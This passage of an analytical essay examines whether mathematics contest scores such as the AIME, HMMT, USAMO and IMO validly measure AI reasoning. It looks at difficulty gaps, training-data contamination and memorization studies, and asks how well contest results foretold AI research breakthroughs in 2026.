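Whenever the model's chance of success differs between problems, the true figure is lower than the formula gives. Separate runs on one problem may well be independent, but a failed attempt is a sign that the problem is hard for the model, so the next attempt is more likely to fail too. Someone who knows only the average therefore can't treat the attempts as independent.

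GPT-5 solved all four problems at least once, which counts against the last row, but four problems are a very small sample. If a quarter of all problems at that level were completely beyond GPT-5, a random set of four would still contain none of them 32% of the time.

The 15 HMMT problems that Epoch AI used as a check are more informative. GPT-5 averaged 78% on them. If it had a 78% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, there would be only about a 3.5% chance that any of the 15 would remain unsolved after four attempts, but one did. This suggests that its chances varied from problem to problem. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, solved the problem that GPT-5 missed, so it wasn't too hard for models of that generation. Epoch AI's explanation looks mostly right for these problems, but the 99% estimate is too high for similar ones.

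The more useful figure depends on whether the answers can be checked. In Lean, a system can keep trying until a proof passes, so the relevant figure is the share of problems it solves within many attempts. On the AIME, single-attempt accuracy matters more, unless the model can check its own work.

### Difficulty mismatch and coverage gaps

A total also depends on how many problems a test has at each level of difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, worked out the consequences. They place each problem at a difficulty z between 0 and 1 and write s(z) for a model's chance of solving a problem of that difficulty. The score on a test with n problems is then expected to be

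score = (s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ))/n

A model's contest score is an average of its accuracy at different difficulty levels, weighted by the number of problems at each level. Contest organisers choose those numbers to suit students, not to measure AI progress.

A made-up test with 20 easy problems, 2 medium ones and 8 hard ones shows how much the weights can matter. The table shows one model's scores through two possible rounds of training, both on this test and on a balanced test with 10 problems of each kind.

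| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score on this test | Score on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 20% | 5% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| After training against careless slips | 100% | 20% | 5% | 69.3% | 41.7% |
| After learning to solve medium problems | 95% | 80% | 5% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Learning to solve medium problems is by far the larger improvement, but it adds only 4 points on this test. That gain is smaller than the standard error of a single run and hardly more than the model would gain by making fewer slips on easy problems. A developer who looked only at this score might well abandon the better training method.

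Sun and colleagues measure two faults of this kind. The first, mismatch, is the average distance that the problems would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the spread the user wants. If the user doesn't specify a spread, they use an even one, since any other would favour some levels without a reason. They prove that a test can misstate the gap between two models by at most the mismatch times L, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. For AIME 2026 the mismatch is 0.085. If L is 1, so the gap changes by no more than 10 points over a tenth of the scale, the AIME can misstate the gap by at most 8.5 points. A model that would lead by 10 points on an evenly spread test must then also lead on the AIME. If L is 2, the possible error is 17 points, so that lead is no longer guaranteed.

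The second fault is a coverage gap, a stretch of the scale with no problems at all. If a model improves only within such a stretch, its score need not change, and running the test more often doesn't help. These are the results for some mathematics tests:

| Test | Problems | Mismatch | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
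| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |

The contests do fairly well on mismatch. None of the four contest sets reaches 0.10, while ten of the 25 tests in the study do, including MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. The contests do worse on gaps. On the AIME, five gaps with no problems make up about half of the difficulty scale. If a model's accuracy rose from 20% to 80% throughout the largest gap of AIME 2024 and nowhere else, the model would gain nearly 11 points on a test with evenly spread difficulty and nothing on the AIME. This is a worst case, because real training is unlikely to improve a model only within a gap.

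The gaps in the AIME sets are mostly due to the small number of problems. Thirty problems placed at random on the scale would leave a largest gap of 0.13 or 0.14 on average, about the same as in the three AIME sets. The AMC set is more uneven. Forty problems placed at random would leave a largest gap of about 0.11, half of what Sun and colleagues found.

Sun and colleagues estimated these difficulties with IRT from the results of 12 language models, which had up to 32 attempts at each problem, so a gap for models may not be a gap for students. They also rescaled each test separately. The middle of the AMC scale is therefore not the same difficulty as the middle of the AIME scale, and the table can't show whether the AMC covers a range that the AIME misses.

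The 2025 IMO had no problems with a human difficulty rating between 25 and 50. A system that could solve everything rated up to 30 and one that could solve everything up to 45 would both have scored 35 points. The 2026 IMO probably separated systems of that strength better, because strong teams lost many points on three of its problems.

Sun and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps. They used a language model to rewrite existing problems to be harder or easier, tested the 12 models on the new versions, and kept those closest to the middle of a gap. Adding three new problems per test shrank the three largest gaps on the AMC and AIME sets by about a third in total. After human reviewers removed faulty problems, the team published longer versions of the tests, including one of AIME 2026 with 53 problems instead of 30. These versions track a model's progress more finely, but there are no human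 scores for comparison because no student has taken them under exam conditions.

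## Contamination and training on contest problems

A contest score is meant to measure how well a model solves new problems. But past contest problems are widely available online, usually with solutions, and models train on much of the internet. When test problems or close copies of them end up in the training data, researchers call it contamination. Some of the ways a model can benefit from past material, though, resemble how students prepare.

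| What happened | Nearest equivalent for a student | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact problem was in the training data | Seeing the paper beforehand | Invalid as a measure of solving new problems |
| A near copy was in the training data | Having practised on a similar problem | Depends on how much work the copy saves |
| The model trained on thousands of problems in the same style | Years of work on past papers | Valid for that contest, less so for other problems |
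| The model looked up the answer during the test | Using a phone in the exam | Invalid |

Looking up the answer is the easiest form of contamination to prevent, because testers can run the model without web access. Contest problems in the training data are harder to deal with, since outsiders rarely know what the data contains.

### Signs that models remember past papers

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models' memory by giving them only the beginning of a problem. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, completed the question exactly as it appears in the MATH dataset, asking when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question.

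The table shows how often two models completed a problem word for word, depending on how much of the text they saw:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% of text | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 55.4% | 4.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |

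Both models came out before the 2025 AIME, yet they completed a few of its problems when given 80% of the text. AIME problems often end with a stock phrase such as "Find m + n", which a model can guess, so the 60% test is a better check for memorization. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods, warns that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory. That matches the Qwen model's result at 80%, but the model completed only six of the 30 problems at 60%.

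Memorizing a problem is also different from memorizing its answer, but the Qwen model had often memorized both for MATH-500. It correctly answered 53.6% of the problems when given only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a set of problems from May 2025, it correctly answered only 2%.

Memory of this kind can also mislead researchers who study training methods. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when Wu and colleagues trained it with random rewards, which carry no information about mathematics. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped, a difference they attribute to contamination. The comparison is imperfect because long arithmetic is very different from contest mathematics, but a method that works only on old problems is suspicious.

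*MathArena* checks for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A model might score higher on the 2024 paper only because that paper was easier, so the comparison uses students' results to account for difficulty. If the top 10% of students scored at least 10 on one paper and at least 9 on the other, a model that scores 9 on the harder paper should score about 10 on the easier one.

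Most models scored 10% to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored nearly 60% higher than predicted. The gap was much smaller on the HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

Adjusting for students' results accounts only for how hard the exams are for people. Models would also score higher than predicted on the 2024 AIME if it happened to have more problems that suit them. That could explain a modest gap shared by many models, but hardly the result for QwQ-32B-Preview.

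The evidence against Meta's Llama models in HARP is more circumstantial. Yue and colleagues suspected contamination because Llama 3.1 405B did slightly better on the hardest problems and sometimes switched to the right answer without explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro led it by 77.5% to 71.0% on the easiest level, but over the three hardest levels Gemini's accuracy fell from 37.6% to 19.3% and then 9.6%, while Llama's rose from 34.1% to 35.5% and then 38.1%. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B also improved slightly over these levels. It's hard to see why real skill would put Llama behind on easy problems and far ahead on hard ones, but only Meta could confirm contamination by checking its training data.

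Some developers now raise the issue themselves. About a year after the AIME 2025 exam, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on it, but warned that contamination may have inflated the score.

### Near copies of new problems

Problems on a new exam can resemble ones already published. The MathArena team used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. The search found similar problems online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems.

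The first problem of the AIME I asked for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when the first divides the second. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

b + 7 must divide 56. With b > 9, it can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. A model that had seen the Quora page would save a line or two of algebra.

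A copy in the training data can help a model more on a harder problem. Problem 10 asked for the number of ways to fill the first three rows of a Sudoku grid, written as a product of prime powers. An earlier forum question was about arranging the numbers 1 to 9 in a 3 × 9 grid. A model that had memorised the total would only have to factorise it.

All eight problems were among the first ten on their exam, which puts them at levels 2 to 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Several leading models scored above 95% at those levels, so the copies can't have helped them much. The copies could have mattered more for a weak model that solved only eight or ten problems in all.

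Web searches and the usual filters both miss many near copies. Developers often remove test problems from training data by looking for runs of words that also occur in the test. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that this kind of check missed several MATH-500 problems in Nvidia's own training data. The problems were in Chinese, and some asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction itself. They shared almost no runs of words with the originals, but training on them still taught the model the answer.

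*DVD* (2026) calls this variant contamination. To test methods of detecting it, the study used GPT-4o to rewrite problems from *Omni-MATH* and other tests, then added the new versions to a model's training data.

### Tests with altered problems

Researchers can also change a problem so that remembering its answer no longer helps. The changes in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), for instance, range from new variable names and typos to versions with no solution. If a model solves the original but not the altered problem, it may have relied on memory, or the altered problem may have been harder.

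That second explanation is especially likely in RIDE, where Li and colleagues set out to make problems harder. They used their IRT difficulty estimates to train a program to predict which of two problems would be harder for models. They then trained Qwen3-8B to rewrite problems, rewarding it when the program predicted that the new version was harder and GPT-5-mini judged it correct. This produced harder versions of the 2023 AMC and AIME 2024 problems. GPT-5 removed faulty problems, and people checked the remaining answers.

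Li and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 21.73% relative to each model's original score, so a drop from three problems to one counts as 67%. The 23 models in their table lost about 9 percentage points on each contest, going from 48% to 39% on the AIME and from 75% to 66% on the AMC. The strongest models lost little. GPT-5 went from 28 AIME problems to 26, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 27 both times, but Llama 4 Scout went from nine to one.

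Llama 2 had one of the largest falls, from eight AIME problems to one, but memorization can't explain it because Meta released the model in July 2023, half a year before the 2024 exam. Eight is a surprisingly high score for such an old model, and may be due to luck or a mistake in the test.

Rewriting can also introduce flaws. In an example from RIDE's training data, a bag holds 100 marbles, and someone repeatedly draws ten and puts them back. The rewritten question asks how many draws it takes to have a 99% chance of seeing every marble, and it tells the solver to use an approximation. The chance that a given marble is still unseen after n draws is exactly 0.9^n, but the approximation uses e^(−n/10). This gives the official answer of 93 draws, while the exact calculation gives 88. A model that ignored the instruction and calculated correctly would be marked wrong.

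Li and colleagues argue that the drops in accuracy come mainly from fragile reasoning. Even when only the surface of a problem changed, many more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the models' reasoning was fragile, they remembered the original problems, or they found the new wording harder to follow.

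### Fresh versions of AIME problems

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, tried to change the numbers in problems without changing the difficulty. GPT-5 turned each problem into a template, with one program to choose new numbers and another to calculate the answer. The second program had to produce the known answer when given the original numbers. Experts then solved the new AIME problems themselves and accepted all of them.

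In problem 10 of the 2024 AIME II, for example, a triangle has a circumscribed circle of radius R = 13 and an inscribed circle of radius r = 6. Given that two particular lines are perpendicular, the problem asks for AB · AC, which is 6Rr, or 468. One new version is in Spanish and has R = 89 and r = 22, so the answer is 11,748. The same method solves both versions, but remembering 468 doesn't help with the new one.

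The table gives the average accuracy of 16 leading models from 2025, in percent:

| Test | Original problems | New versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |

GSM8K is widely available but easy. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as the last AIME problems, but few people use it. Cheng and colleagues therefore conclude that rewriting alone doesn't lower scores and that familiarity explains why scores fell on the AIME. Familiarity would also explain why they fell more on the older AIME.

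All 16 models did worse on the new AIME 2024 problems, but they faced the same 60 problems, made from the same 30 originals. If changing the numbers makes a few of those originals harder, every model's score falls. The drop was larger for AIME 2024 than for AIME 2025 by about four problems out of 60. When Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 write the new versions instead, the drop for AIME 2024 was again about twice the drop for AIME 2025. This makes a few badly chosen numbers an unlikely explanation, though the new versions still came from the same originals.

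Added difficulty can't explain one of the failures. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 board, but when the new version used a 1 × 2 board, small enough to list every placement, it treated the board as 2 × 2. Added difficulty could explain another failure, in which Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed with a 12-sided polygon. The change raises the number of colourings from 256 to 4,096, so a person would find the new version harder too.

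AIME organisers choose numbers that students can manage by hand, so replacing them with random ones may make the problems harder. Beyond-AIME's original numbers may not have been chosen this way, in which case replacing them might not lower scores. But harder numbers should affect both years of the AIME about equally, so even if they explain the whole fall on AIME 2025, they would leave about half of the fall on AIME 2024 unexplained. The results therefore suggest that familiarity raised scores on AIME 2024 by roughly 7 to 14 points, which is close to MathArena's estimate.

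Cheng and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to make new versions of an exam held after all the models' training had ended. If familiarity is the cause, scores should not fall from the original exam to the new versions. The 2026 AIME would qualify for all 16 models.

### How far new contests solve the problem

The simplest defence against contamination is to use a contest held after the model was trained. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a blog post on a Claude model released that May, reports that the model scored 96.7 on the 2026 USAMO and says the exam's date rules out contamination. The date rules out only exact copies, since the training data can still contain near copies of the problems, as the 2025 AIME showed.

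Whether an exam is uncontaminated also depends on the model being tested. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, notes that AIME 2025 was held on 6 and 12 February 2025, so it is a clean test only for models whose training data ends earlier. *Seirênes* (2026), which presents another training method, uses two generations of Qwen models. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5 but not to the Qwen3 models from July 2025, so a fair test of both required AIME 2026.

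A new exam is a clean test for only a short time. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026*, a ready-made test for models, takes all 30 problems and their answers from a public dataset, which future models can train on. Researchers also keep using old exams after newer ones appear. In October 2026, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still reported results on AIME 2024 and 2025. It acknowledged the evidence of contamination and included an HMMT exam as a more recent test, but that exam was 20 months old.

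New contests are also small. The five that MathArena first used had 149 problems in total, only six of them from the USAMO, so chance strongly affects the scores. Testers could pool several years of contests, but that would bring back older problems.

Contests do not get harder as models improve. Cheng and colleagues tried to make harder problems automatically. They changed the task as well as the numbers, and kept the hardest of up to five versions. On 14 problems from the 2024 AIME II, this lowered average accuracy from 85% to 59%. The top four models on the original problems were within 1.4 points of each other, but their scores on the harder versions spanned 11.5 points. The method failed on AMO-Bench, a set of very hard olympiad problems, where accuracy rose from 32% to 40%. One likely reason is that a program has to calculate each answer, which favours problems that can be solved by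 checking cases.

### Practice on the contest style

A model can do well on a completely new contest because it has trained on thousands of similar problems. Students prepare in the same way, and their scores still count. The main difference is scale. DAPO-Math-17K, a public training set for models, has about 17,000 problems, which would take a student more than nine years at five a day.

Such training can help even very small models. After training on over 10,000 problems rewritten by RIDE, Qwen3-0.6B went from three to six correct answers on AIME 2025, and Gemma3-4B went from four to six. The gains could partly be luck, but one would expect this kind of training to produce them.

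Practice on one final-answer contest also seems to carry over to others. *MathArena* reports correlations above 97% between models' rankings on the AIME, HMMT and Stanford's SMT. A high AIME score in 2025 was therefore good evidence of ability on similar contests, but little evidence of ability on the USAMO, where models had to write proofs.

Developers can also tune a model to a contest without training on its problems. If they try several versions of a model and release the one with the best AIME score, they favour versions that by chance suit that exam. *MathArena* counts this as a form of contamination too. The published score will tend to be too high, though this isn't cheating in the way that memorising the answers would be. A new AIME removes the advantage that came from the particular problems, but not what the model has gained from practice with the format.

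## Whether contest results predict research and other reasoning

The fourth assumption behind the contest scale is that a model that ranks higher on it will also reason better on other problems. Testing this requires a way to compare contest problems with research problems. People usually compare them by how long each would take a person. The expert ratings can't be used for this because MOHS only covers problems that a student could solve in an exam.

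### Working time as a unit of difficulty

When OpenAI announced its gold-level IMO result in July 2025, its researcher Alexander Wei described progress by how long top human solvers spend on a problem. His rough figures were 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. The last two are close to the average time the exams allow per problem, 12 and 90 minutes.

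If the sequence continued, the next steps would be 1,000 minutes (about two working days), 10,000 minutes (four weeks) and 100,000 minutes (ten months). Ten months is a realistic length for a research project, so by this extrapolation research would be only three more steps of the same size.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had already built a method around the same idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. The calculation uses a logistic curve:

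P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the one-parameter IRT model again, except that METR calculates difficulty from human time instead of estimating it from a table of results. Each doubling of the task's length divides the model's odds of success by e^β. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so the odds fall by a factor of 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then have these chances:

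| Human time for the task | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

For an 80% chance of success, the task has to be about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which agrees with METR's direct measurement of the 80% horizon.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Contest mathematics, science questions and programming all gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. The horizon grew fastest on a mock AIME, doubling about every three months. On METR's original software tasks, it had doubled every seven months since 2019 and perhaps every four months in 2024.

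The AIME figures rely heavily on guesswork because METR had no record of how long people spend on each problem. Its researcher Thomas Kwa, who had taken the exam four times, assumed that the longest of the 15 problems takes five times as long as the shortest and that the times add up to 180 minutes. Under these assumptions, the first problem takes about 5 minutes and the last about 24. To account for failed attempts, METR then divided each time by the estimated success rate of a student who scores about 10. Such a student is estimated to solve the last problem one time in ten, so its adjusted time is about four hours.

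For a contestant who always solves the last problem, it would still be a 24-minute task. The choice of contestant therefore changes its length tenfold, from 24 minutes to four hours, which is equivalent to ten months of AI progress at a doubling time of three months. Both lengths can be fair descriptions of the same problem.

The method is also risky where human time doesn't predict difficulty for models. METR found that human time predicts difficulty well for programming contests, but that the length of a video hardly affects how well models answer questions about it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models did about as well on long questions as on short ones. For the mock AIME, the slope was steady across weak and strong models. But Kwa had assigned the times by problem number, so this mostly confirms that later problems are harder for models, as they are for students.

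Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, dislikes working time as a measure for a different reason. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, he said that a professional mathematician might well take longer over an IMO problem than a good contestant. The contestant is in a hurry and knows which few techniques are likely to work, while the professional experiments with examples. If so, the 100-minute figure reflects the solver's contest training as much as the problem's difficulty.

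### The case against extrapolation in 2025

Many mathematicians thought in 2025 that the IMO golds had little bearing on research. Emily Riehl, writing in Scientific American, compared the nine hours of the olympiad with the nine years a research problem can take. She quoted Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there.

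Litt made a similar point in a comment that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reposted two days after OpenAI's announcement. Litt called the golds "obviously immensely impressive" but answered "Obviously not" to his own question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon. Good research takes months or years, and he expected AI to struggle with long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

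These remarks reflect some real differences between contest and research problems. An IMO contestant knows that each problem has a solution, that it is short enough to find in an afternoon, and that it needs no theory beyond the olympiad syllabus. The committee chose each problem partly because its solution is neat. A researcher has none of these assurances. A conjecture may be false, or its proof may depend on something nobody has proved yet. Litt described a problem he first tried in 2016 and solved in 2024, using an ingredient that did not exist until 2023. Researchers also have to decide which question to ask.

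Buzzard's story is a weaker objection for a model than for a student. The young Buzzard presumably lacked several years of study, and a model has already been trained on most of what he went on to learn. In the January interview, Litt argued that this knowledge makes models harder to compare with people. A person with limited knowledge who solves a hard problem often has to discover that some intermediate result ought to exist and then prove it, while a model that has memorised the literature can recall the result. The same question then tests the person's reasoning but the model's memory, so a high score doesn't imply the same things about both.

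That argument applies less to the olympiads than to harder tests, because olympiad problems need few advanced results. But it explains how a model could look like a strong researcher on tests without being one, which is how Litt saw the models of early 2026. He said he asked them for ideas on every open problem he thought about and the answers were "almost always nonsense". He guessed they were adding a percent or two to mathematicians' productivity.

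### Research results in 2026

According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest mathematical problems. That month an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder, a news site, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

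By July someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps for which a certain determinant, calculated from the map's partial derivatives, is a nonzero constant. Such a map can be undone near any point, and the conjecture was that the whole map can be undone by another polynomial map. A single such map that sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

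In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which, by its account, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said each solution had cost less than $2,000. In September it used an unreleased model to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

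On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The hypothesis locates the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed, and it implies a tight limit on how much the count of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

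In January, Litt told Epoch AI that he expected AI to solve none of the Millennium problems autonomously within ten years, and at most one to be solved by anyone. Two were solved within ten months. He had also bet at 3 to 1 that by early 2030 AI would not be able to produce, on its own and for about $100,000, papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the top journal in his field. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August that he had conceded.

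### Whether the contests foretold these results

Set side by side, the contest scores and the research record at least rose together:

| Date | Contest results | Research |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1 scores 74% on the AIME | Tao compares o1 to a mediocre graduate student who needs many hints |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | Gold-level scores at the IMO | Litt puts the open problems AI has solved at the level of an easy or medium IMO problem |
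| Spring 2026 | OpenAI's models score 95% to 98% on the USAMO | Unit distance conjecture disproved |
| July 2026 | Perfect scores at the IMO | Jacobian counterexample found by then |
| September to November 2026 | No higher score is possible | Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis settled |

Someone who had trusted the contests would have been closer to the truth than someone who dismissed them. That is some evidence that contest results are predictive, but it's a low standard. Most abilities of AI models improved between 2024 and 2026, and programming scores would have risen alongside the research results too. If contest scores predicted the research results, someone should have been able to use them to work out roughly what would happen and when.

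Working time gives a rough way to extrapolate from contest problems to research. Going from 100 minutes to 100,000 minutes, or about ten months of work, takes ten doublings. Counting from July 2025 and using METR's range of two to six months per doubling, AI should reach ten-month research projects between March 2027 and July 2030. The mathematicians would have thought this extrapolation reckless, but it was too cautious, since the unit distance result came in May 2026.

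Part of the error comes from comparing a model's first success at tasks of a given length with its horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Models first succeed at tasks of a given length well before their horizon reaches it. By METR's curve, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would still complete one in 50 four-week tasks, so a company that tried several hundred such problems could announce several solutions. The curve is doubtful this far from the data, but a few famous successes still don't show that a model can solve half of all problems of that size.

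The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit on the scale because no person had solved it, so there is no human completion time. The 167 years of failed attempts give only a lower limit. METR's software figures would not have suggested it either. AXRP's *47* (2026), a January podcast episode, discusses an estimate of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If that had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 30 hours by November.

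People who knew the contest record did not expect these results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. The perfect IMO scores were four months old by then. Claude had failed in an earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis, and according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, even Anthropic did not expect the techniques from that attempt to lead to a proof.

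The order of events also fits the contest scale poorly. The scale places research beyond the hardest olympiad problem, yet OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture two months before any system had a perfect IMO score. The model might well have solved the 2026 IMO paper in May, but the IMO takes place only once a year, so nobody could have known that from contest results. By about the time the research results began, the AIME was useless for ranking the best models and the USAMO nearly so.

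Success in contests mostly came before the research results. It was good evidence that models could build a long correct argument, which research also requires, but it didn't help predict when the research results would come.

### Which of the 2025 objections still stand

The objection about length has held up least well. In early August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set Claude to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. A group of Claude agents worked for eleven days, writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so this was not research in the usual sense. It did require consistency over a very long task, which Litt had listed as an obstacle. Lean made this easier by catching every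 mistake as it happened, whereas a mistake on page 3 of an ordinary research argument can go unnoticed until page 80.

Models can also solve problems that, unlike exam questions, come with no guarantee of a solution. Two of the 2026 results disproved conjectures that people had believed, or at least worked on, for decades.

A harder objection to answer is that the companies may have picked problems that happen to suit machines. Willison pointed out that OpenAI gave the cost of its ten solutions but not the number of other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions in 20 attempts would be very impressive, but ten in 2,000 would mean a success rate of half a percent and a total cost of $4 million. The Jacobian conjecture may also have been unusually suitable, because its answer was one short object that a computer can check.

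Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis ends this debate because people had been naming it for decades as the problem to watch, so nobody can say that Anthropic searched the list afterwards for something easy. He is right that this removes most of the suspicion for this one problem, but it doesn't establish the success rate on ordinary open problems, which matters more to most mathematicians.

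It is hard to tell whether an AI has had a new idea. In a January interview, Litt said he would be impressed by a technique with no precursor in the literature, an interesting new definition, or a good conjecture. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain all of these. But Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him as calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Litt had imagined such a case in the same interview, a Lean proof of a hard theorem from which nobody could easily extract a human argument. An IMO grader can tell a clever solution from a laborious one within minutes, but making that judgment about this proof may take years.

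The objection about choosing the question has held up best. People posed all the problems in the table, some before anyone now living was born. People also helped choose how to approach them. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already making progress when OpenAI announced its solution. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work was based on a programme started by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Buckmaster and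 Alpöge announced a stronger result of their own on the same day as the Riemann proof.

One small exception is Claude's earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but without being asked, it raised a lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic describes this as an unintended byproduct and adds that Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising that a failed attempt contains a publishable result takes some judgement, but it is still far from deciding what a field should work on next.

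Tao thinks good questions could become scarce. In a comment that Willison quotes, he compares open problems to a resource that AI companies are mining faster than anyone can replace it. He worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions because even a rumour can set off a rush to solve the problem first. If he is right, finding good questions, which contests don't test, is becoming more valuable than solving them.

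### Tests above the contests

Several tests are meant to cover the range of difficulty between the IMO and open research. Epoch AI's FrontierMath has four difficulty tiers of original, expert-level problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI, models had between them solved 57% of the problems by October 2025, and Greg Burnham estimated that less than 70% were within reach of the models of the time. These figures count a problem as solved if any model ever solved it, so they are much higher than the score a single model would get in one attempt.

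The problems have ratings for background (how advanced and obscure the required knowledge is), execution (how much detailed calculation the solution involves) and creativity. Burnham told Litt that Google's Deep Think scored lower on problems with high ratings for background or execution, but that the creativity rating made no difference to its score. He said GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. Either the models were equally good at creative and routine problems, or the problems that looked creative did not require creativity from a solver who knows the literature. Litt favoured the second explanation.

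He also suspected that the way people write such problems limits what the problems can test. The mathematicians who contribute are busy and tend to write problems they already know how to solve, which guarantees that existing techniques are enough. Or they write a problem in a field that is new to them, and it turns out to be easy for an expert. Some questions come down to finding a formula in a paper and putting numbers into it. One contributor to Tier 4, the hardest tier, avoided this by setting himself a two-week research project and turning the result into a problem. But in general, FrontierMath problems are like contest problems in that somebody already knows the answer and the answer is short.

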